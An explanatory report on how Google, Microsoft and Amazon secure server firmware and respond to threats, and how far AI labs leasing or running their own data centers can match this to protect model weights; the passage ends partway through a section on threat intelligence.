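# Hyperscaler security capabilities and how far AI labs can match them in their own data centers

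## Server firmware, and who runs the machines frontier labs use

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers worldwide on hardware it largely designs itself. The largest are Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Over many years, they have built defenses beneath the software they rent out: their own security chips, control over the low-level code in their servers, teams that track hostile hackers, and staff who can respond to a break-in across a whole fleet. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have mostly rented machines from them and from other providers. OpenAI and Anthropic now want more say over the data centers they use, but a lab that takes over the machines must also defend them. People disagree about how well a lab can do that and how much of the work it can buy from others.

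A lab needs to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, more than anything else. RAND, an American research organization, built its 2024 study of AI security around them because anyone who steals the weights gets the result of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. The thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them.

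Attackers can reach a model's weights through firmware, the software stored on a hardware component that runs beneath the operating system and starts and controls the component. An attacker who controls the firmware can often bypass the passwords, access rules and monitoring tools in the software above it.

### One server, from power-on to a training job

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The server discussed here is in the computing zone, and administrators reach it from the management zone.

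The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the first part of a server to start, running as soon as the server is plugged in and before anyone switches it on. It is a small separate computer on the server's main board, with its own processor, memory and network connection. Staff use it to restart the server, watch its screen and reinstall its software remotely, even when the operating system is down. An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same, and on many boards can also rewrite the main boot firmware. Wiping the server's disks does not remove the attacker, because the BMC keeps its software on its own memory chip.

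The BMC then lets the main processor start. The first substantial program the processor runs is the boot firmware, usually of a type called UEFI, which prepares the memory, finds the attached devices and loads the operating system. This firmware runs before any security software, and whoever controls it can alter the operating system as it loads. Guo and Tomlinson list BMC and UEFI threats separately among the dangers to AI data centers.

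The boot firmware loads the operating system from a storage drive, which has a controller with its own firmware. Malicious drive firmware can return altered files or keep data it was told to delete. Encryption limits the damage if the main processor encrypts everything before it reaches the drive. If the drive does the encryption instead, the attacker controls the component that holds the key.

The network card starts next. Training requires servers to exchange data so fast that the cards in AI clusters read and write memory directly, without involving the processor, a technique called remote direct memory access. An attacker who controls the card's firmware can copy or redirect traffic and, if the server does not restrict the card's access, read the main memory.

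Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, also run firmware, which manages their memory, power and links to neighboring chips. As Guo and Tomlinson describe, the model's weights sit in high-speed memory packaged with the accelerator, so compromised accelerator firmware is as close to the weights as an attacker can get. It could also quietly corrupt the calculations.

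Once everything is running, scheduling software assigns the server its share of a training job. The server loads data, computes, exchanges results with thousands of other machines, and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, to storage. During the job, the weights pass through the accelerators, network cards and drives, each with firmware from a different team or company.

The set of components also changes. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the scale of a new AI data center, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Every replacement card or drive comes from a warehouse or repair shop and brings its own firmware into the machine.

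### How an operator checks what a server is running

Engineers have a few tools against these attacks, and one example illustrates them all. A lab's server runs version 7 of its boot firmware, which the manufacturer released to fix a flaw in version 6 that let intruders take over the start-up process. An attacker has stolen the password to the server's BMC and tries to install firmware.

The attacker first tries a doctored copy of version 7, which *signing* stops. Before release, the manufacturer computed a cryptographic hash of the genuine firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signed it with a secret key. The server hashes the doctored copy, checks the result against the signature using the manufacturer's public key, finds a mismatch and refuses to start the code.

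That check is worthless if an attacker can rewrite the code that performs it. The first check must therefore run on a hardware component that can recognize the right public key and whose instructions nobody can change after manufacture. Every later check assumes that this component, called the *root of trust*, works correctly. Nothing inside the server checks the root of trust itself, so it matters a lot who designed and made it.

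*Measured boot* adds a record. Before each layer of software hands over control, it hashes the next layer and passes the result to a security chip, which folds it into a stored value by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next layer)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the stored value but cannot set it directly, so the final value depends on every layer that ran and the order in which they ran. If the server starts anything other than the approved software, the final value will be different, and the altered software has no practical way to make it match the expected one. Measured boot doesn't block anything on its own, but it leaves evidence that the lab can use in two ways.

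In *sealing*, the lab encrypts the key to the server's disk so that the security chip releases it only when the stored value matches the one from a normal start with firmware version 7. The disk stays unreadable under any other firmware. In *attestation*, the server sends a signed report to another machine. Before the lab sends model weights to the server, a checking machine sends the server a random number. The security chip signs that number together with the stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the checking machine compares the value with its list of approved values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid report.

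So the attacker instead installs the genuine version 6, which still has the flaw. Its signature is valid because the manufacturer signed it. Only *revocation* prevents this. Someone must already have made the old version unacceptable, usually by raising a minimum version number that the hardware cannot lower again and by removing version 6 from the list of approved values. This is easy on one server, but in a fleet of tens of thousands, some machines are switched off, some are in repair, and some have failed the update. An operator who revokes too early locks out its own servers.

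Even when these checks work, a signature shows who approved the firmware, not whether it has flaws. A measurement taken at start-up will not reveal a later break-in. A server can also pass attestation for its boot firmware with a network card that nobody measured. Much therefore depends on who holds the signing keys, who maintains the list of approved values and who ensures that revocations take effect.

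### Five levels of security

How good these protections need to be depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill. Five security levels correspond to them:

- **SL1:** the system can likely stop amateurs.
- **SL2:** it can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who spend moderate effort or do not single out the target.
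- **SL3:** it can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** it can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly the intelligence services of major states.
- **SL5:** it could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

The wording weakens at the top, from "likely" to "plausibly". The levels are also more a shared vocabulary than a measurement. RAND described its attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum. Its scores for what each category can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. A level applies to a whole system, including its staff and buildings, so a security chip alone can't bring a lab to SL4. Firmware matters most at the upper levels, where the attacker has the resources to develop an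 implant or tamper with a part before delivery.

### Four ways to get a machine

AI labs routinely lease capacity from hyperscalers, data center operators and GPU-focused cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reported in September 2026. Who controls each layer of the leased systems matters for security.

| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Who controls firmware and BMCs | Who runs the building |
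|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler or its landlord |
| Renting from a specialist GPU cloud | The GPU cloud or its financiers | The GPU cloud, mostly with firmware from the server's manufacturer | The GPU cloud or its landlord |
| Leasing a building and running one's own machines | The lab, or a company that leases them to it | The lab | The landlord or a contractor |
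| Owning everything | The lab | The lab | The lab |

A lab that rents from a hyperscaler gets the hyperscaler's firmware security but has to trust much of it without being able to verify it. The lab also puts its weights on machines that a competitor administers. Confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts data in memory while a machine processes it, is meant to reduce that exposure. A specialist GPU cloud may give the lab an entire server, which removes the risk of another customer breaking out of a shared machine. However, the cloud company normally keeps control of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC).

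A data center is lab-run if the lab chooses the hardware and runs the machines, even if another company owns the building. Actual contracts can be hard to classify. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes AI XPV Platform, a company that borrows money, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Legal ownership of a rack is weak evidence of who holds its BMC passwords. Since Google designed the chips, their firmware presumably comes from Google or its partners wherever the racks are installed.

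### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI wanted to build its own data centers in 2025 but could not finance them on competitive terms, according to reporting by The Information, summarized in early 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. OpenAI owned no data center at that point. It had hoped to make a site in Milam County, Texas, its first self-built one, but its partner SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. Under a compromise announced in January 2026, SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and operates the 1.2-gigawatt data center and OpenAI leases it (SB Energy, 2026). The three companies also agreed to a wider partnership for building to OpenAI's own data center design.

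OpenAI controls the design of the computing cluster's architecture, the cooling, the racks and the power supply, according to The Information. Tom's Hardware took this to mean full say over the hardware. Control of the design puts OpenAI in a strong position to demand particular security chips or firmware from suppliers. Who will administer the servers day to day is still unclear, since "operate" can mean running the building or running the machines in it.

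OpenAI has kept adding sites on similar terms. By September 2026 it had announced another 3 gigawatts in Georgia and 8 in Ohio. Vantage Data Centers is also building a Texas campus for OpenAI, called Stargate Frontier. On November 20, Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that construction there was well underway and that the state had just approved the gas plant to power the campus.

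Anthropic has moved further toward leasing its own data centers since September. At the start of 2026, it had only rented from cloud providers and was hiring people to lease data centers of its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, according to a report from The Information relayed in Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. In August, Anthropic and two investors, including Macquarie, set up Theseus Infrastructure to develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026).

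Firm commitments followed around September 30, under a program that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Partners obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock offering, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In November, the Financial Times described the program as chips that Anthropic controls, in data centers built to Anthropic's specifications, according to *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek account of the newspaper's reporting. About a dozen data centers were then under construction across North America, and one in Louisiana, with about 245 megawatts of computing capacity, should open in 2027. Anthropic Direct looks closest to leasing a building and running one's own machines, but because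 partners manage the data centers while Anthropic controls the chips, it remains unclear how much of the running Anthropic will do itself.

The stated motives are lower costs and less dependence on suppliers who are also competitors. Anthropic warned investors that those suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business, but it will still rent from them for years. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quoted Wall Street Journal figures of $111 billion in commitments to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, plus up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda.

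Tom's Hardware reported that both labs are also looking at existing sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to serve users sooner. A site that serves a model needs a copy of the model's weights, so each small site in someone else's building is another place where those weights need protection.

### Three positions

Some argue that the hyperscalers have a lasting advantage, because security chips such as Google's Titan, Microsoft's Cerberus and Amazon's Nitro are part of a system of firmware control, threat intelligence and practiced incident response that took many years to build. Others argue that a lab can now buy or adopt most of this, since manufacturers sell servers with similar protections and anyone can use open designs such as Caliptra, a root of trust that can be built into chips. A third group argues that neither hyperscalers nor labs can withstand a determined attack by a state today,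 and that the gap between current practice and proposals such as the SL5 Standard matters more than the gap between hyperscalers and labs.

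## The case for the hyperscalers from hardware and firmware control

Security chips alone give a hyperscaler little advantage, because server makers sell machines with them already on the board. The stronger advantage is in the systems that act on the chips' firmware measurements. In Google's fleet, a machine that starts the wrong firmware cannot prove its identity to other machines. The scheduler then gives it no work, and repair software returns it to an approved state. A lab can get the measurements by buying a similar chip, but it still has to build a certificate authority (the service that certifies each machine's identity), make the scheduler depend on it, and automate repairs across tens of thousands of servers.

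Google, Microsoft and Amazon each built such a system in their own way. Most of what is publicly known about these systems comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### Titan, from the factory to a working machine

Titan is a small security chip that Google introduced in 2017. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) explains that Google designed the chip's logic in-house to make a hidden backdoor less likely. *How Google enforces boot integrity on production machines* (Google, 2024) describes how Google integrates the chip with the rest of its fleet.

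During manufacture, each Titan chip receives unique random data and turns it into a key that no other chip has. A secure device on the production line endorses the key so that Google can later tell a genuine chip from a counterfeit. According to Savagaonkar and Porter, Google also records each chip's origin in a database, and several administrators must act together before the offline certificate authority issues a chip its identity certificate. This makes it hard for one corrupt employee to introduce a counterfeit.

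On a Google server, Titan starts before the BMC. It sits between the memory chip that holds the boot firmware and the component that reads that firmware first, such as the BMC. When the power comes on, Titan runs code that nobody can change after manufacture, which tests the chip's memory and checks the signature on Titan's own firmware. Titan then verifies the server's boot firmware and keeps the rest of the machine in reset until it has finished. Google thus knows what the machine ran from the very first instruction. The boot firmware goes on to measure the kernel or hypervisor, which measures the programs above it. (A hypervisor is the software that divides one server into several virtual machines.)

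These measurements matter because of the *machine credential*, a pair of keys with a certificate from Google's certificate authority. Before two machines in Google's production network exchange traffic, each checks the other's certificate. The credential reaches a machine in four steps:

1. Google's automation software starts an update and tells the credential service which firmware and software versions the machine should run.
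2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan chip for a sealing key that Titan will use only if the machine has started those versions.
3. The credential service compares the conditions attached to the key with the versions it expected. If they agree, it issues a credential.
4. The credential service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine stores the result on its disk.

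At every later start, Titan decrypts the credential only if the measurements match the policy. If an intruder installs the genuine but flawed version 6 of the boot firmware from the earlier example, its measurement does not match, so the credential stays encrypted. The server cannot authenticate itself, receives no jobs or user data, and waits for Google's automated repair.

Google calls this "implicit attestation". A machine's ability to use its credential is evidence that it started approved software. This method also makes revocation easier in a large fleet. When Google patches a flaw, it issues new credentials that work only with the patched version and revokes the old ones. A server that was switched off or in repair during the update can't rejoin with old firmware, so nobody has to track it down first.

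This arrangement would let whoever controlled the credential service admit a compromised machine or shut out healthy ones. To keep any one person from having that control, Google runs separate credential systems for each region, allows no employee to act alone, and keeps some root keys offline in safes, according to Google (2024) in *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*.

Physical access remains a weak point. Google's threat model includes an attacker who taps the connection between the main processor and Titan to steal the credential after Titan decrypts it. In May 2024, Google was still developing a standard defense that uses Caliptra inside the processor's chip.

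### Recovering from a flaw in Titan itself

Titan's firmware can have flaws too, and an attacker who controls it could falsify every measurement. To prepare for this, Google tied Titan's keys to its firmware version. Titan's fixed hardware measures the bootloader, which checks the firmware's signature, reads its version number and passes that number to the part of the chip that produces keys. According to Google, firmware version X can obtain keys for version X and all earlier versions, but not for later ones.

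Google does not set out the exact calculation. A one-way hash chain would have the same effect and serves here purely as an illustration. Suppose the chip allows for 100 firmware versions. The hardware turns its unique secret into a key K₁₀₀ and computes the others downward:

Kᵥ = H(Kᵥ₊₁)

H is again a hash function. Firmware version 7 receives K₇. It can hash K₇ to get K₆, hash K₆ to get K₅, and so on, but it can't practically get K₈, because that would require reversing H.

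Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in version 7. Google releases version 8 and encrypts each machine's new credential with K₈. An attacker who fully controls version 7 and has even copied K₇ out of the chip still can't open the new credential. But version 8 can compute K₇, so it can read everything Titan sealed before the update.

Titan also includes its firmware version in the endorsement that accompanies its signatures, so a chip running version 7 cannot pass as one running version 8. When a machine uses its new credential, Google can therefore conclude that the machine's Titan chip started the patched firmware.

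Even with versioned keys, the attacker may already have read secrets that K₇ protected, so Google has to replace those secrets as well as the firmware. Versioned keys also depend on the code and circuits beneath the firmware, so a flaw in Titan's unchangeable boot code or in the hardware that derives the keys would probably force Google to replace chips.

A lab could copy the mathematics quickly, but it would be harder to reissue every machine's identity at short notice, while training jobs are running, without cutting off healthy machines. Google has the systems to do this, though it does not publish how long a fleet-wide replacement takes or how often one has gone wrong.

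### What Google's own boards add

Titanium is Google's name for the larger hardware design around Titan. It includes Google's own circuit boards and separate processors that take over encryption, storage and network traffic from the main processor. Google leaves unneeded connectors and debugging ports off the boards, which gives a malicious technician fewer places to attach a device.

Once a machine is on, the BMC on its board accepts network connections only through TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, and ALTS, Google's protocol for services that must prove their identity to each other. A stolen BMC password alone would probably not give an attacker access.

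Google also runs some servers that it did not design, such as those behind its X4 machines. For these servers, a Titanium processor relays traffic between the network and the manufacturer's management system, so Google does not have to rely on the manufacturer for logins, permissions or encryption. This shows that Google can bring outside hardware under its own control, which weakens the idea that a company must design every board to protect its fleet.

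Two other features guard against an insider sending defective firmware to thousands of boards at once, which could leave them unable to start. First, Titan should reject firmware that Google has not authorized. Second, a separate set of wires links the security chips on a machine to a main one that holds backup firmware for critical parts. Google reports that its newest designs can rebuild a whole machine from one working Titan chip.

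Google protects stored data in a similar way. The encryption keys are never kept permanently on the machine that holds the drives, and Google can make the release of a key depend on the machine's firmware. Someone who steals a drive or alters a server's firmware then gets only encrypted data. Google also restarts and re-measures the whole server between customers who rent it without a hypervisor, because such a customer could try to leave malicious code in its firmware.

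### Microsoft's Cerberus

Microsoft's Cerberus chip sits between a server's processors and the flash memory that holds their firmware. It intercepts every attempt to read or write that memory, so it can check firmware before a component runs it and block unauthorized changes while the server is operating.

Cerberus checks firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of authorized versions. Each chip has its own identity, with a chain of certificates leading back to a Microsoft certificate authority. Cerberus sends its measurements to the Host Attestation Service, a central system that decides whether the server may join Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and run customers' work. According to Microsoft, the measurements can cover the server itself, its BMC and all peripherals. Microsoft lists malicious administrators and some supply-chain attacks among the threats that Cerberus helps to stop.

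Google seals the credentials that identify each machine, so a machine with the wrong firmware can't unlock them. Microsoft instead has each machine report what it is running to a central service, which rejects any machine with the wrong firmware. Both approaches keep a suspect server away from customers' data.

Through a program called Project Odyssey, Microsoft has also tried to secure parts that change hands before they reach a data center. Suppliers upload a signed list of the security chips they have made. Staff can check each chip's identity against that list during assembly into servers and racks, when the racks arrive, and before a server starts work. Microsoft protects the list with an append-only ledger, so that even a highly privileged administrator could not change an entry unnoticed. Servers should then repeat the check periodically, and Microsoft can remove one whose board somebody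 has swapped. Microsoft named Lenovo as one of the participating suppliers.

This matters in an AI data center, where failed parts need replacing every day. The program also depends on buying power, because suppliers have to change their factory procedures to take part. Lenovo's supply-chain director said joining was easy and saved the company from developing its own system, but a customer that orders fewer servers may find suppliers less willing. The program tracks the identities of security chips, so it cannot detect changes to a component that has no such chip.

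### Amazon's Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) moved server management off the main board entirely with its Nitro System. Every type of server launched since the start of 2018 on EC2, its server rental service, uses Nitro, according to *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024).

In a Nitro server, customers' software uses the main board's processors and memory. AWS's software for control, networking and storage runs on separate Nitro Cards, which have their own processors and firmware. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust and the only route between the server and AWS's control systems, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*.

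At start-up, a second device, the Nitro Security Chip, keeps the main processors and the BMC in reset. The Controller first checks its own firmware, step by step. If it detects a change, it does not decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS removes the server from service. Otherwise the Controller checks the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware, then signals the Security Chip to let the processors and the BMC start. While the server runs, the Security Chip intercepts attempts to write to the board's firmware memory, even if a customer completely controls the main processors.

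The BMC communicates with the Nitro Cards over a private connection, so an attacker on the data center's network has no BMC login page on which to try a stolen password. The Security Chip can also block the BMC's path to the main processor.

The Nitro Hypervisor is unusually small, with no network software, ordinary file system or command line. AWS's *Passive communications design* says that the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller and never initiates communication with the rest of the system, so AWS can treat any attempt to do so as a sign of a flaw or a break-in and raise an alarm. AWS also says it has proved mathematically that no message from the network can cause a memory error in the Controller code that reads incoming commands.

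AWS makes a stronger promise than its rivals about its own staff. It claims that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, because it built no mechanism for doing so. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, and AWS checks and logs each one. As a result, engineers can't investigate a rare fault on the server where it occurred. They have to reproduce it with the customer's help on special machines outside the production fleet. Most operators rely on being able to debug production servers directly, and a lab whose engineers debug new clusters every day might find that hard to give up.

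| | Google: Titan and Titanium | Microsoft: Cerberus | Amazon: Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Titan chip on the board | Cerberus chip on the board | Nitro Controller, on a separate card |
| How it controls firmware | Holds the machine in reset while it verifies the boot firmware | Intercepts access to firmware memory and checks it against a manifest | Checks all system firmware before the Security Chip releases the processors |
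| What keeps a bad machine out | The machine cannot unlock its credential | The Host Attestation Service refuses it | The machine cannot finish starting, and AWS removes it |
| Protection of the BMC | Authenticated connections only, with a proxy for outside designs | Measurement of the BMC's firmware | Private connection to the Nitro Cards |
| Limits on staff | Joint approval for administrative actions, plus confidential computing | Tamper-evident records and firmware checks | No login, and a restricted set of logged commands |

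### What outsiders have checked

The best-known outside review concerns Nitro. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022 to review the architecture of Nitro's design. NCC Group focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's management interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*).

Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims that NCC Group reviewed. Four are that AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server, to reach customers' content through an administrative interface, to read content in encrypted storage, or to read encrypted network traffic. The other three concern the management system: every use of an administrative interface requires permission, AWS logs every use, and servers run only tested and signed software installed by an authorized deployment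 service. NCC Group found that "as a matter of design" there were "no gaps" that would compromise these claims.

Because this was a design review, its finding holds only if AWS built the system as described. A design review cannot establish that every server in the fleet matches the design or that the code has no exploitable mistakes. The review is also more than three years old, and AWS has since added new hardware and a new layer beneath the hypervisor.

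The evidence for that layer, the Nitro Isolation Engine, is of a different kind. AWS moved the job of separating virtual machines from the hypervisor to a much smaller program. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines start and how much memory they get, but it must call the Isolation Engine to carry out any operation that touches a customer's data. Mulligan (2025) pointed out in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, when AWS announced the engine, that the boundary therefore separates customers from AWS's own hypervisor as well as from one another.

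AWS's engineers wrote the program in a restricted form of the Rust programming language and specified its intended behavior mathematically. They then used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that the program behaves as specified. The models and proofs have grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving.

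The proof establishes that the verified operations do what their specification requires, always finish, and never cause memory errors or crashes. It also shows that one virtual machine can't change another's private data. For secrecy, the engineers used a property called noninterference:

if s₁ ~ s₂, then step(s₁) ~ step(s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are two possible states of the server, and ~ means that an observer cannot tell them apart. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of two machines with the same public value and different private values. If a program sets the public value to 1 or leaves it unchanged depending on the private value, the observer can tell the machines apart and learns something about their private values. The proof rules out such leaks, except for information that the specification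 allows a virtual machine to release.

The proof is strong evidence, since testing can only sample a program's behavior, but it covers a narrow area. It assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, as Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. It currently covers the main operations for starting, running and stopping virtual machines, along with power management and some error handling. Chong and colleagues list PCI device management as future work. That is a significant gap for an AI lab, because accelerators normally connect to their server as PCI devices.

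The Isolation Engine runs only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. The first of these servers, the M9g and M9gd, are not machines for training frontier models. The proof is also AWS's own work. Its proof tools are open source, and AWS plans to let third parties inspect the program and the proofs, which would let them judge whether the specification describes the right thing.

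*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists four items under the heading of independent validation: the NCC Group review, AWS's white papers on Nitro and on the Isolation Engine, and AWS's contract terms. Only the NCC Group review came from outside AWS. Google cites an even narrower third-party review, which covers how one of its storage features protects encryption keys. Microsoft says that Cerberus complies with the US government's guidelines for resilient firmware, and the company has published project information on GitHub. Outsiders can use that information to study the design, but not to check how Microsoft runs its fleet.

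### Whether the protections reach AI accelerators

The companies built these systems mainly for general-purpose servers, so a lab needs to know whether they also protect machines with TPUs, Trainium chips or GPUs.

According to AWS, Nitro's protections cover all Nitro-based servers with its own Trainium and Inferentia chips or with GPUs in the P4, P5, G5 and G6 families. AWS says its ban on staff access also applies to data that customers send to an accelerator, and that the controls behind the ban are part of its service terms. In April 2024, AWS announced plans to keep data encrypted all the way to Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, AWSInsider (2024) reported. NCC Group had finished its review before that announcement. In 2026, Wilson told a conference that Nitro enforced confidentiality across AI accelerators and that operators must not see model weights while a model runs.

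Google says a built-in root of trust can measure the firmware on GPUs and TPUs as well as ordinary processors, but it does not specify which TPU generations have this feature. It also says its control systems reject any server whose reported hardware and software differ from the expected configuration. Google gives less detail about the network, where some of its machine-learning systems use "proprietary transport security mechanisms" in place of its usual encryption. A lab would want to know what these mechanisms are, because weights travel across those networks throughout a training run.

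Microsoft says Cerberus can verify all peripherals, including network cards, but does not specifically mention GPUs or its own AI chips. Based on that description, a GPU server in Azure should get the same checks on its boot firmware and BMC, though it is less clear how deeply Cerberus inspects the GPU's firmware.

The hyperscalers' protections therefore appear to cover the servers that hold accelerators. There is less evidence that they cover the firmware inside the accelerators, which sits closest to the weights. It is also unclear how many of the protections still apply when a chip is installed outside the hyperscaler's buildings. A TPU in a data center that Anthropic leases may have the same root of trust as one in Google's own, but the root of trust is of limited use unless someone runs the credential service, scheduler and repair system that act on its reports.

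### When the provider is the insider

A lab that relies on these systems gains protection from outsiders, but a competitor still has physical control of the machines.

A critic publicly raised this objection on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models, as Amazon and Google already did. In its security policy at the time, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that it could not keep that promise against its own cloud providers. Claude was available in many of their regions, so copies of the weights were presumably stored in many ordinary data centers. A senior executive at a provider could send a team to one of them and have the access records altered. With unlimited physical access, the critic argued, a competent team could read the weights from a running machine.

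Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company required the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario fell outside the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders. He thought fewer people had authorized access to the weights at the cloud companies than at Anthropic. He also guessed, without much confidence, that someone who could log in to the same machines but lacked that authorization would struggle to steal the weights.

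The two sides disagreed partly about what "insider" meant. To the critic, it meant someone who worked for Anthropic, and if a competitor's executives also counted as insiders, the promise would not cover one of the likelier thieves. They also disagreed about motive, though neither side's estimate was based on data. The critic put the chance that one of the three companies would think a theft worth attempting within a year at around 6 percent. An opponent put it near zero, because such a theft would be a serious crime and being discovered would hurt the company far more than the weights would benefit it.

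Defenders of the cloud companies cited AWS's Nitro System, arguing that if AWS built no way for its staff to reach customers' data, an executive's order would not create one. This is a good answer to the threat of a single employee, however senior, who tries to use the normal management system. NCC Group's findings support it, and few labs could currently claim that their own administrators lack such access.

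Nitro offers weaker protection against AWS acting as a whole company. AWS writes Nitro's firmware, holds the keys that sign it and runs the service that installs it. Nitro's rules prevent an employee from acting alone to put code on a server, but several people with the right authority could approve a malicious update together. NCC Group's seven claims also don't cover someone who opens a running server and probes its hardware. AWS encrypts the main memory of its newer servers, which makes such an attack harder, and Google lists rogue staff with physical access among the threats that Titanium addresses. Both companies still control their own systems despite these measures.

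AWS says that Mantle, the software that runs models for its Bedrock service, gives AWS operators no technical way to reach customer data. Bedrock's customers are the businesses that send prompts to a model. The weights belong to the lab that supplied the model, so a lab would need a separate commitment that covers them.

Confidential computing can reduce how much a lab has to trust its cloud provider. Google uses it on CPUs and GPUs to isolate customers' work from Google's administrators. Nvidia's version for GPUs works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, and that virtual machine treats the hypervisor and system administrators as untrusted. Before sending its weights, a lab can ask for reports signed with keys that trace back to Intel, AMD or Nvidia, so it does not have to rely on the cloud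 provider's own assurances. AWS also lets customers build servers that their own staff cannot access, according to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*. A lab could use such servers to reduce the number of its employees who can reach the weights.

This separation between the chipmaker and the operator is harder to get with TPUs and Trainium. Google and Amazon designed those chips and run the machines that contain them, so a signed report from the chip would come from the company the lab wants to guard against.

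## The case for the hyperscalers from threat intelligence and incident response

To anticipate attacks, an operator needs threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who is attacking, with what tools and from which machines. Size probably matters more for threat intelligence than for hardware such as security chips that reject unapproved firmware. An attacker who tries the same trick on a thousand companies will usually hit some customer of Google, Microsoft or Amazon early on, and the provider can then block the trick for all its other customers. Many attacks will be new to a lab that watches only its own systems, and it may not notice them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 percent of the victims whose cases it investigated in 2024 first learned of the break-in from someone outside, in some cases from the attacker's ransom note.

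### How an observation becomes a block

Some threat intelligence data comes from honeypots, decoy computers that imitate vulnerable servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so almost every visit is worth examining. Other data comes from customers, such as sign-in logs that show an account connecting from two continents within an hour, or mail filters that catch the same malicious attachment arriving at hundreds of companies. Investigators who help a customer after a break-in learn what the attacker did once inside, which a decoy seldom reveals.

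The companies call these records "signals". AWS defines its intelligence signals as notifications that its security tools generate, so a signal is not the same as an attack. One phishing email can produce several signals, such as the filter's verdict, the click on the link and the unusual sign-in that follows.

A single signal rarely proves much, so analysts combine them. Microsoft (2026) argues in its *Digital Defense Report* that comparing records from devices, accounts, email and networks can reveal attacks that no single source would show. Suppose a decoy in Frankfurt records an unfamiliar attack from a rented server. The same server appears in the sign-in logs of a law firm in Ohio, an hour after an employee there opened a suspicious email. Analysts can now link the two incidents. They have the server's address and a sample of the attacker's code, and can search other customers' records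 for both.

Analysts then group the activity by attacker. At first they usually don't know who is responsible, so they give the group a provisional label. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number, and Google uses "UNC" (for "uncategorized") and a number. They merge or rename groups as evidence accumulates. This work is useful even if nobody learns the attackers' names. Blocking one internet address may work only until the attacker rents another, but analysts who know how a group registers its domains and sets up its servers can sometimes find the next server before the group uses it.

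Finally, software acts on the findings. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), a Czech account of a recent AWS study, Amazon combines data from its decoys with other information about its network traffic. AI models search the combined data for new techniques, and Amazon's systems automatically turn those techniques into signatures, the patterns that its detection services look for in customers' accounts. According to AWS, another Amazon system, Sonaris, analyzes network traffic and automatically restricts anyone hunting for exploitable flaws. A mistaken block can cut off a paying customer, which is one reason decoys are so valuable. They provide examples of hostile traffic with few innocent visitors mixed in.

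A simple formula shows how much the number of decoys matters. If an attacker probes a random fraction f of the internet's addresses and a defender has n decoys spread among them, the chance that at least one decoy sees the attacker is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

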